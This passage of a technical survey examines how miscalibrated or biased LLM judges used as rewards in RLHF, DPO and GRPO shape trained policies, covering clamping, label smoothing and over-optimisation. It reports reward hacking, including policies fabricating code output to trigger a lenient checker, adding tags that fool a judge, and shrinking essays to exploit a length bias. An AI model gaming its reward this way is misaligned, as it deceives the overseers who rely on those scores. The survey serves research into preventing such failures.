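They also had the judge reason step by step before it answered. This pushed the probabilities to nearly 0 or 1, and they were no longer well calibrated. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* later measured this effect in GPT-4o. When the model compared two responses, its verdict on a 0-to-1 scale had an average standard deviation of 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it.

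Bai and colleagues made the labels less extreme by clamping them, moving any probability outside a chosen range to the nearest end of it. Clamping to 20–80% improved the results slightly, and clamping to 40–60% improved them further, so they used the narrower range for their main results. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. The policy trained with reasoning and clamping was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on soft labels without reasoning.

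These findings have shaped practice, but the evidence for them is thin. The paper describes the improvements from the different kinds of label as qualitative and gives no scores for them. It also used a pretrained model as the judge without reasoning, but a model already trained with RLHF to be helpful as the judge with reasoning, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference in calibration.

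Clamping is not always necessary either. Lee and colleagues also used soft labels from a judge that reasoned first, and they describe no clamping. But they averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders of the responses, which itself moderated the labels. If the judge reverses its verdict when the order changes, two near-certain probabilities average to about 0.5.

### What clamping changes

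The gap formula shows how strongly clamping acts. The table gives the gap that each kind of label asks for.

| Judge's probability for A | Soft label | Hard label | Clamped to 20–80% | Clamped to 40–60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | no limit | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | no limit | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.73 | 0.99 | no limit | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | no limit | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | no limit | 1.39 | 0.41 |

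A ceiling of 0.60 keeps the target reward gap for any single label to at most 0.41, which limits the damage from confident errors. If the judge gives 0.98 to the worse response, the unclamped target is a gap of 3.89 in the wrong direction, more than nine times the clamped target.

Whether clamping improves the labels overall depends on the judge's accuracy. If a judge always says 0.98, clamping its label to 0.60 brings the reward gap closer to the correct one only if the judge is right less than about 90% of the time. If the judge is right 75% of the time, the correct gap is 1.10. Clamping to 20–80% gives 1.39, which is much closer than the 0.41 from the narrower range, even though the narrower range worked better in the experiment.

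The narrower range may therefore have worked better for a reason other than calibration. Nearly all the labels were close to 0 or 1, so clamping turned them into 0.4 or 0.6. These carried no more information about the judge's confidence than hard labels do, and the main change was smaller gaps between reward scores. Smaller gaps have the same effect as a higher KL coefficient, so raising the coefficient might have moderated the policy just as well, but Bai and colleagues used the same settings in all their reinforcement learning runs. The clamp also applied only to the AI labels for harmlessness. Human helpfulness labels trained the same reward model, so clamping may have shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

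Clamping also discards justified confidence. A judge might justifiably put 0.99 on A when A declines to explain how to build a bomb and B gives instructions, but only 0.62 when A is just a little more polite than B. Clamping to 40–60% turns both labels into 0.60, so the reward model is trained toward the same reward gap of 0.41 for both pairs.

Clamping the judge's stated confidence doesn't change the direction of any error. If the judge prefers flattering answers, its labels still favour them, and the reward model still learns to score them higher, though by a smaller margin.

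### Assuming a fixed rate of wrong labels

Label smoothing replaces every hard label of 1 with 1 − ε and every 0 with ε, where ε is the assumed share of wrong labels. The target gap is log((1 − ε)/ε). *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used an ε of 0.05 for its reward model, which makes the gap 2.94, the same as for a judge that always gives 95% confidence. With an ε of 0.4, the labels become 0.6 and 0.4, the same values that clamping gave the near-certain verdicts in the Constitutional AI experiment.

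Smoothing ignores the judge's confidence and assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Even if that is true, it doesn't recover the right probability, as Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, showed. Suppose 80% of people prefer A and a random error flips 10% of the recorded votes. The data then shows 74% for A, because the errors have already pulled it towards 50%. Smoothing with ε at 0.1 pulls it further, to 69%. Their corrected loss works in the opposite direction:

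[(1 − ε) · ℓ(label as recorded) − ε · ℓ(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this loss equals the loss on the original votes, so it recovers the 80%. But it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, where ε is the fraction of labels that are wrong. That is about 1.6 times as much if 10% of the labels are wrong and 25 times as much if 40% are.

The experiments trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and 40% of the preference labels were flipped at random. One group of policies was trained against a reward model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and the other with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

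| Average true reward after training | Reward model and PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, no remedy | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 40% flipped, label smoothing | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 40% flipped, corrected loss | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Smoothing helped when training a reward model but made DPO worse, so a result for one method doesn't apply to the other. The corrected loss did best in both cases, but the test favored it because the errors were random and it was given the error rate. A judge's errors usually aren't random, and their rate is usually unknown.

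*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used human preference dataset, are noisy, and argues that noise in preference data is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. If so, smoothing with a single error rate of ε = 0.1 would assume too much noise in the easy pairs and too little in the hard ones.

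Still, smoothing has worked well in some recent reward models. *GRAM* (2025) found it critical for training reward models that give their verdict as a token, even though earlier work had found little benefit for language models in general. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) used it for a music reward model trained first on pseudo-labels (labels produced by a model) and then on human preferences. Without smoothing, the loss on human data rose sharply during pseudo-label training while accuracy changed much less, a sign of growing overconfidence. With smoothing, final accuracy rose from 75.2% to 77.8% on musical quality and from 71.0% to 74.0% on how well the music matched the request. But the smoothed version also trained for only 1.5 passes through the pseudo-labelled data, so shorter training may account for some of the gain.

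### Using confidence as a weight

Geometric averaging, a variant of DPO, uses the judge's probability to decide how hard to push the policy. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) multiplies the gap g inside the loss by 2q − 1, where q is the judge's probability for the response it prefers:

ℓ(g) = −log σ((2q − 1) · g)

A verdict with confidence 0.5 has no effect, and one with confidence 1 gives ordinary DPO. At any confidence above 0.5, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, so the judge's confidence affects how fast the gap grows but doesn't set a target for it. The policy's probabilities therefore won't match the judge's, even if the judge is well calibrated.

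In return, this method is less sensitive to overconfidence. At the start of training, a judge that reports 95% confidence when 73% is correct pushes the policy about twice as hard as it should (0.90 instead of 0.46). Under cross-entropy, the same overconfidence makes the target gap three times too large. The weight cannot exceed 1, so a near-certain error counts no more than it would with a hard label. However, the method assumes that the judge is more often right when it is more confident, which was barely true of some of the judges described above.

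The study trained small PaLM 2 models on labels from a larger one, averaged over both orders of each pair of responses. Soft labels with cross-entropy often did worse than hard ones, which conflicts with the results of the Constitutional AI experiment. In writing everyday plans, the policy trained on hard labels beat GPT-4 66% of the time, compared with 36% for soft labels and 72% for geometric averaging. The ranking was the same on helpful dialogue, but the differences were smaller.

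Soft labels did teach the policy to predict preferences well. On pairs that included text from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which was absent from training, the policy trained on soft labels was the most accurate on average, while the one trained on hard labels was right only 62% to 66% of the time. The study attributes the contradiction to how the policies wrote their answers, which was by always taking the most likely next token. A policy trained on soft labels stays closer to the original distribution of text, so its most likely answer may still be a mediocre one that was common in that distribution. Hard labels push the policy further towards the preferred answers.

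Another possible explanation is that the large PaLM 2 model that labelled the training pairs also judged the results, so a policy that followed that model's preferences more closely would win more often, whether or not people shared them. Such a test cannot detect the harm from a judge's overconfidence. In another experiment, which used labels from the policy's own implied preferences, hard labels made the policy worse while geometric averaging still improved it. Hard labels therefore seem riskier when the source of the labels is weak.

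### Averaging verdicts or keeping only the consistent ones

A developer can also ask the judge more than once and use the disagreements among its answers. Bai and colleagues did this by writing 16 principles and drawing one at random for each pair. Similar pairs therefore received labels based on different principles, and the reward model learned something like the average. Suppose ten principles lead the judge to choose A at 0.98 and six lead it to choose B at 0.98. The average probability for A is 0.62, which implies a reward gap of about 0.49, compared with 3.89 for a single label of 0.98. They found the reward model behaved more robustly than with a single principle, though again they gave no figures.

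Using several principles helps to the extent that they lead to different mistakes. Many of the 16 were similar, and the same model applied them all, so a systematic error in the model's judgment would affect every label. Averaging over several samples of written reasoning likewise reduces errors that vary between samples but not errors the samples share. It would have produced soft labels even for the judge that reasoned first, but would have taken several times as much compute per label.

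A stricter approach is to judge each pair in both orders and keep it only if the verdicts agree. This assumes that the judge's mistakes show up as inconsistency. It removes many verdicts that depend on position, but also useful information. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Llama-3.1-8B was right 57% of the time on RewardBench when each order produced its own verdict and a disagreement counted as a tie. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders before choosing a winner raised accuracy to 73%. The judge was often more confident in the order in which it was right. The study did not test how this affects a policy trained on the labels.

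Filtering out pairs on which the judge contradicts itself can also make a reward model more overconfident. Judges contradict themselves most when two responses are close in quality. Averaging the judge's verdicts gives such a pair a label near 0.5, which teaches the reward model that the responses are nearly equal. If the developer drops the pair, the model never learns this, and the remaining hard labels all train it to score responses far apart.

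*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) describes a problem that can get through the filter. Qian trained a Chinese model with 0.6 billion parameters to write essays that sound less like AI. The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, passed a test on 16 pairs with known answers. It then compared 382 pairs of essays in both orders and gave the same verdict both times on 307. After DPO on 89 of these, the judge gave the new essays an 83% win rate over the original model's in 24 test comparisons, with ties counted as half. But training on 240 pairs cut the median essay from 237 characters to 75, although the prompts asked for about 300.

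The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs on which it agreed with itself. The filter kept these verdicts because the judge preferred short essays in either order. Using only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters didn't solve the problem either, and the median essay still fell to 121 characters. Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen essays partly fixed this. The median rose back to 156 characters, and the judge still preferred the result 77% of the time. But this didn't change the labels, and even among pairs of nearly equal length, the judge had picked the shorter essay 62% of the time.

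## When a miscalibrated reward changes what the policy learns

Qian's judge would still have preferred short essays if it had stated lower confidence. A judge that ranks responses correctly but exaggerates the differences between them does much less harm, and sometimes none. The effect of each kind of error follows from the formula for the optimal policy, π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), because any distortion of the reward r directly enters the exponent.

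### Exaggerating every difference by the same factor

Suppose the reward multiplies every true gap by 3. The exponent in the optimal policy becomes 3r/β, which equals r/(β/3), so the policy is the same as one trained on a correct reward with a KL coefficient one third as large. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same optimum to correct uncertain rewards one response at a time, but a uniform exaggeration needs only one correction for the whole run.

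In the earlier example, an overconfident judge turned a correct gap of 0.99 into one of 2.94. If β is 1 and the policy initially writes A and B equally often, the optimal policy writes A 95% of the time instead of 73%. Raising β to 3 reduces the effective gap to 0.98 and restores the 73%. A developer who tunes β against a trustworthy measure of quality makes this correction without needing to know that the judge was overconfident.

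Some training runs don't need any correction for the reward's scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models on hard labels, which left the scores miscalibrated, and rescaled the scores only after the experiments. They argued that rescaling earlier would probably have made no difference. Their optimiser, Adam, adapts its steps to the typical size of the gradients, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant leaves the steps almost unchanged. But they set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all their runs. When the loss includes a penalty, stretching the reward makes it larger relative to the penalty, so the penalty's coefficient, β, needs retuning.

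### Exaggerating some prompts more than others

A real judge is unlikely to stretch every gap equally. In tests by Michael and colleagues, models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In a simple example, two prompts each have two responses that the policy starts out writing equally often, and the correct gap between the responses is 1. The judge gets the gap right on one prompt and triples it on the other. The table shows how often the optimal policy writes the better response to each prompt.

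| β | Prompt with the correct gap | Prompt with the tripled gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 62% | 82% |
| 3 | 58% | 73% |

With a correct reward and β at 1, both shares would be 73%. No single β achieves that with the miscalibrated reward, because a low β over-optimises the prompt with the tripled gap and a high β leaves the policy nearly unchanged on the other prompt.

At β = 1, the policy writes the better response 95% of the time on the prompt with the tripled gap, and that prompt accounts for 82% of the total KL divergence. The policy therefore moves furthest where the judge is most overconfident. If the judge is most overconfident on hard prompts, those are also the prompts where it most often picks the wrong response.

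### Making mistakes at a constant rate

Some judges only accept or reject an answer. Suppose one accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, with no pattern to its mistakes. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.3, so the expected gap is 0.6 instead of 1. In general the gap is

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

As long as J, the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, is positive, correct answers still earn more reward on average than incorrect ones. The judge's mistakes shrink that difference. When J is 0.6, the effect is the same as multiplying the KL penalty coefficient β by 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

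In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues tested this on Python programming problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and no KL penalty, and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | J | Solved after training |
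|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

A judge that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved the model, but one slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed its performance. In Rad and colleagues' theory, all judges that are better than chance (positive J) lead to the same final accuracy, and random mistakes only delay it. Their runs ended after 1,410 steps, before the noisier ones had caught up, so the experiment confirms the direction of learning but does not show that the runs reach the same final accuracy.

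The two rows with J at 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong answers does more damage than rejecting correct ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) doesn't support this as a general rule. It reports the best average unit-test reward from each run of training a model under many combinations of the two error rates. The reward was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30% and 0.851 with both at 40%. When the two rates were swapped, sometimes accepting more wrong answers gave the higher reward and sometimes rejecting more correct ones did, and nearly every combination had only one run.

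*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random mistakes mostly slow learning, but also lower the final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a KL penalty. The formula implies the same for a KL penalty. With β at 0.3 and a policy that starts out right half the time, a perfect judge leads to 97% correct answers, and the judge with J at 0.6 leads to 88%. The size of the loss varies widely between models. In one experiment the review cites, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were reversed, even though J was still 0.4, while a Qwen model lost only four points at 40%.

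### Making mistakes that follow a pattern

Now suppose a judge has the same error rates, but it accepts every wrong answer with a particular feature, such as a confident closing line, and rejects every other wrong answer. At the start, half the policy's answers are correct, 15% are wrong with the line and 35% are wrong without it. The judge still accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. But a wrong answer with the line now earns 1, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average, and a wrong answer without the line earns 0.

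The table gives the share of correct answers under the optimal policy.

| β | Perfect judge | Random mistakes | Mistakes tied to the closing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 65% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 88% | 69% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 55% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 100% | 2% |

The two faulty judges produce similar policies when β is large, but when β is small, one produces a nearly perfect policy and the other a policy that is almost always wrong. A calibration test on the starting policy's answers would not have distinguished the judges. For each judge, 75% of the answers it accepts are correct, so both would be perfectly calibrated if they reported 75% confidence in every acceptance.

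In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced mistakes of this kind. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add long decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer, and then corrupted the program's verdicts. With correct verdicts, both models improved from about 20% to about 90% accuracy. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled well below 90%. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that accuracy collapsed to 0.6% when the checker accepted any response containing "python", compared with 85.6% with correct verdicts.

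With "Certainly", the models added a friendly opening to otherwise ordinary arithmetic, but with "python", they wrote code and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by averaging the advantages that a perfect checker would have given to all responses containing a given trigger. When a trigger was common at the start, training collapsed if this average was negative and stalled at a mediocre level if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to die out.

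The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In one test, the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, and training stalled. In another, it accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but the results were worse, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate. A third checker rejected every correct answer in English, so its error rate began near 100%, but this only delayed training because the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

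Using the correct checker on one step in ten mostly rescued the runs that had stalled. The collapsing runs needed it on every other step, and even then the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

### What GRPO removes and what it adds

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which cancels any error that shifts all the scores for a prompt equally, so a judge can be lenient on one prompt and harsh on another without doing harm. It also divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the scale of the scores. This corrects for a judge that exaggerates the differences between responses more on some prompts than on others, which no choice of β could do.

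But this works only if the judge stretches the scores themselves by a constant factor. An overconfident judge usually distorts probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the stretch is uneven. In the next example, a judge gives the probability that each of three responses is better than a reference answer, and its overconfidence triples the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
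|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probability | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Advantage | −0.98 | −0.39 | 1.37 |
| Overconfident probability | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.999 |
| Advantage | −1.26 | 0.07 | 1.19 |

The judge ranks the responses correctly in both cases. But its overconfidence puts the second response above the group's average score, so training makes that response slightly more likely instead of less likely.

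Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies meaningless differences. If a judge scores four equally good responses 0.701, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.699, the advantages are as large as if one response were clearly best and another clearly worst. Lukassen and colleagues found that changes in order or tone shift scores by much more than this, so when the policy's responses are all similar, much of what GRPO amplifies may be noise.

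Accept-or-reject verdicts have a similar problem on hard prompts. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, a perfect judge rejects them all and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the judge accepts one by mistake, that response gets an advantage of 2.65, while a correct response in a group that is half correct gets only 1. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers makes at least one such mistake in 94% of these groups. Over many groups, the effects of these mistakes tend to cancel out if they are random but add up if they are systematic.

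Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, makes even random mistakes more harmful on hard prompts. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. For the judge that accepts 90% of correct and 30% of wrong answers, this difference is 61% of what a perfect judge would give when the policy is right half the time. It falls to 38% when the policy is right only 10% of the time, because false acceptances then make up most of the variation in the rewards.

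### When the order is enough

In some methods, only the judge's ranking affects the result. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so any distortion that preserves the order leaves the choice unchanged. The same is true of training on hard labels. It also holds for GRPO with division by the group's standard deviation if each group has two responses, because the higher-scored response then always gets an advantage of 1 and the lower-scored one gets −1.

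The scale of the judge's scores matters once training compares scores across prompts. Dr. GRPO, for example, leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, so prompts with wider gaps between scores have more influence on the policy. An overconfident judge therefore shifts training towards the prompts on which it is most overconfident.

Calibration errors also matter when a developer adds the judge's score to another reward. Suppose a long answer is really 0.2 better than a short one, and the developer subtracts 0.3 for exceeding a length limit. The short answer should get the higher total reward, but if the judge exaggerates the difference to 0.6, the long answer gets it instead. Similarly, a developer who keeps only responses scoring above a fixed threshold, such as 0.9, for further training will keep more bad ones if the judge is overconfident.

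A fixed reward for "I don't know" is perhaps the clearest case. If this answer gets 0.6, the policy should attempt a question only when it has at least a 60% chance of being right. But suppose the judge gives an average of 0.8 to attempts that are right half the time. Guessing then gets a higher average reward than "I don't know", even if the judge ranks the attempts at each question perfectly. Subtracting the group's mean doesn't help, because only the attempts' scores are inflated, not the fixed reward.

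### Errors that speed up learning

The damage from an error also depends on what the policy already tends to write. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a Princeton study from April, divide reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones according to how they affect the growth of the true reward. They begin with how training changes a response's logit, the raw score from which the model computes the response's probability. In the simplest case, where training on one response doesn't affect the others, the logit changes at the rate

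π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

A response becomes more attractive only if its reward is above the policy's current average, and common responses move faster than rare ones.

Some errors are therefore benign. If a judge overrates a bad response but still scores it below the average, training still makes that response less likely. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect over a limited period of training. However, in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, some rare triggers spread when they tended to accompany correct answers.

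An error in the reward can be beneficial if it keeps the policy from getting stuck on a mediocre response. Shang and colleagues ran simulations in which the best response earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy writes the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time, the average reward is −0.44, and the formula raises the mediocre response's probability about 26 times as fast as the best one's. The policy soon writes the mediocre response almost every time, which brings the average reward close to 0.8. The best response then has only a small advantage and is too rare for its probability to rise quickly. If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response is above the average, and the policy moves towards it directly. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough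 at the start.

By the same reasoning, a judge's error can be harmful without looking like reward hacking. A judge may give a bad but common response a middling score. The best response still scores highest, but the policy can get stuck on the bad one for a long time.

They tested the idea on instructions with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint the response met, and the other gave a point only if it met both. When one constraint was much easier for Qwen3-1.7B than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the two were about equally easy at the start, both rewards usually worked. There were exceptions, including cases where the model learned both only with half points.

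A judge's graded scores help when every attempt fails, but generous partial credit can hinder the policy's learning when partly correct answers are common and fully correct ones occasionally appear.

The classification is hard to turn into a test of a judge. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 different reward models, treating another reward model's scores as the true reward. They modified the standard accuracy score to ignore mistakes on responses scored below the policy's average. The modified score was usually better at predicting which reward model would produce the best policy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer who could identify mediocre responses well enough to underrate them on purpose would also have little need for the judge.

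### Optimising too far

In the example with the confident closing line, the share of correct answers rose from 50% to 69% as β fell, then dropped to 2%. Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in real training runs. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked its true reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward under reinforcement learning followed

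R(d) = d(α − b · ln d)

where α and b are constants fitted to the data. The term with α describes the initial gain and the term with b how quickly it runs out. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

α − b · ln d − b = 0, so ln d = α/b − 1

The gain at the peak is b times d. It falls to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

The curve also implies that stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late. At half the distance to the peak, the policy has 85% of the largest possible gain, while at twice the distance it has 61%. These percentages don't depend on α or b. But Gao and colleagues caution that the formula probably fails very close to the starting point.

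Random noise alone would not produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, a higher score always means a higher true reward on average. If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, each extra point of score brings an average of half a point of true reward, so the score exaggerates differences by a constant factor of two. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the policy moving towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the scores stop tracking quality. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gain lasted longer.

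*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits DPO and related methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Correcting for length didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. They proved that, in a simplified model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

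√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the limit on the KL divergence. The limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which justifies about twice the KL divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

They tested how the best gain depends on M, using up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The square root of log M explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the best gain, although log M did almost as well. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. But these tests selected or reweighted existing responses and didn't train a policy, and the labels had no systematic bias relative to the true reward because the same model supplied both. With a biased AI judge, more comparisons teach the reward model the judge's preferences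 more precisely, including the wrong ones, so they don't justify moving the policy further in the same way.

### A small judge and gradient regularisation

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed over-optimisation directly with an AI judge. They trained small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, was given the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, the ratings kept rising after the smaller policy's accuracy on test problems had begun to fall. The policy had learned to add extra brackets and HTML tags that caused the judge to misrate its responses.

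Their remedy assumes that loopholes like this are narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. They therefore subtract a penalty proportional to the squared length of the policy's gradient, which steers training towards regions where the reward changes slowly. Estimating the penalty requires computing a second gradient after slightly shifting the policy's parameters. In their mathematics runs, this made each policy update take about two and a half times as long, but generating the responses took far longer than either version of the update.

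| Accuracy on test problems | 0.5B policy, exact checker | 0.5B policy, AI judge | 1.5B policy, exact checker | 1.5B policy, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty reduced accuracy when an exact checker supplied the reward, but when the judge did, it improved accuracy and kept the larger policy from collapsing. Gradient regularisation did better than the KL penalty in every case. For both policies, an exact checker with no regularisation beat the best result with the judge, so neither method made up for the weak judge.

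The judge was tiny and several generations old, and the study reports only one run for each setting of the larger policy. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour responses the judge consistently overrates, because the reward is also flat around those responses. A steady preference for long or flattering answers might be an example, but the mathematics experiments did not test for this kind of bias.

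### Distrusting the whole reward at once

A developer who suspects a judge but doesn't know where it fails can raise the KL penalty β or stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that these have much the same effect. Whatever the KL penalty, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a stronger penalty just made the policy stop sooner. They warned that this might depend on their training settings, and later results suggest that the true reward can also depend on the route the policy takes.

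Ackermann and colleagues tested this with reference resets, which periodically replace the KL penalty's reference policy with the current policy. In theory, the optimum after i rounds is the same as with a single penalty of β/i. But in a summarization experiment, a policy trained with resets beat the reference summaries 78% of the time, compared with 62% for the ordinary KL penalty, and no fixed β matched it. They attribute this to the resets leading the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate.

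Raising β corrects for uniform exaggeration, but random mistakes require lowering it because they already weaken the reward. If the judge's J is 0.6, β should be 0.6 times as large. If J is negative, no β makes training worthwhile. Rad and colleagues show that a KL penalty then limits the damage but still leaves the policy worse than it started.

Early stopping requires knowing when the true reward has peaked. A developer can't tell this from the judge's scores if they keep rising, so people or an exact test must check some of the answers. In the runs by Ackermann and colleagues, the gradient also grew sharply when the policy began to exploit the judge, which could serve as a warning sign that takes less work to monitor. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a KL limit taken from another method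 is a poor guide to when to stop.

Both methods also limit what the policy learns where the judge is right. In the example with the confident closing line, the best β gives 69% correct answers. A larger β keeps the policy from adopting the line, but also keeps it from abandoning the wrong answers that the judge correctly rejects.

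## Judge errors that the policy learns as rules or exploits

A developer needs to know where the judge is wrong to limit the damage without losing what the judge gets right. Average calibration doesn't show this because errors can cancel out, as in the earlier example of longer and shorter responses. Errors can depend on the kind of question as much as on the form of the answer. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of confidence scores that are too high for citations in functional analysis and too low for the capitals of US states.

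### Calibration within groups

A stricter condition applies the definition of calibration to each group separately. Let p be the judge's probability that an answer is correct, and let Y be 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. For a group g, such as questions about capitals or answers of more than 200 words, the condition is

E[Y | p = c, answer in g] = c, for every c between 0 and 1

Multicalibration requires this, within some tolerance, for every group on a list. The groups can overlap, so a long answer about a capital counts in both. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* sorts each group's verdicts into bands of confidence and takes the largest error in any band as the judge's bias for that group, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

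The condition only covers groups that the developer thought to list, and small groups are hard to check. A group that makes up 1% of 1,000 labelled verdicts has only ten. If the judge is right 80% of the time in that group, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

Judges that only accept or reject can hide errors in the same way. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on questions about perovskite solar cells. For one question-answering system, a judge that saw retrieved evidence but no reference answer reported an accuracy of 52.2%, when the true accuracy was 52.6%. But it had accepted 26% of the wrong answers and rejected 24% of the correct ones. These figures imply that about 24% of the answers it accepted were wrong, and each of those wrong answers would have earned the full reward in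 training.

### Capitals the policy knew but stopped giving

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which of a judge's errors affect the policy's answers to questions it never saw in training. In 814 runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward for an answer was 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 otherwise. The reward for "I don't know" was 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the chance of acceptance was above 50%. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing.

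Most of the judges were open models of about the same size as the policies. They were given the question and the answer, but no reference answer, and returned a probability that the answer was correct. Answers counted as correct if this probability was above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted about half of Llama's wrong answers to factual questions about the best-known subjects in PopQA, and Llama learned to answer almost everything. Yue and Vance therefore also tested stricter thresholds. At the strictest, which was 0.982 for this judge and Llama, the judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

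Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 were about the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers at the strict threshold. When Yue and Vance then tested Llama on other former states, it refused to answer for 98% of the 187 whose capitals it had named correctly before training, but for only 1% of present-day states. Llama had named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples before training, but it answered "I don't know" in all six runs afterward.

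When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama could still correctly name 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

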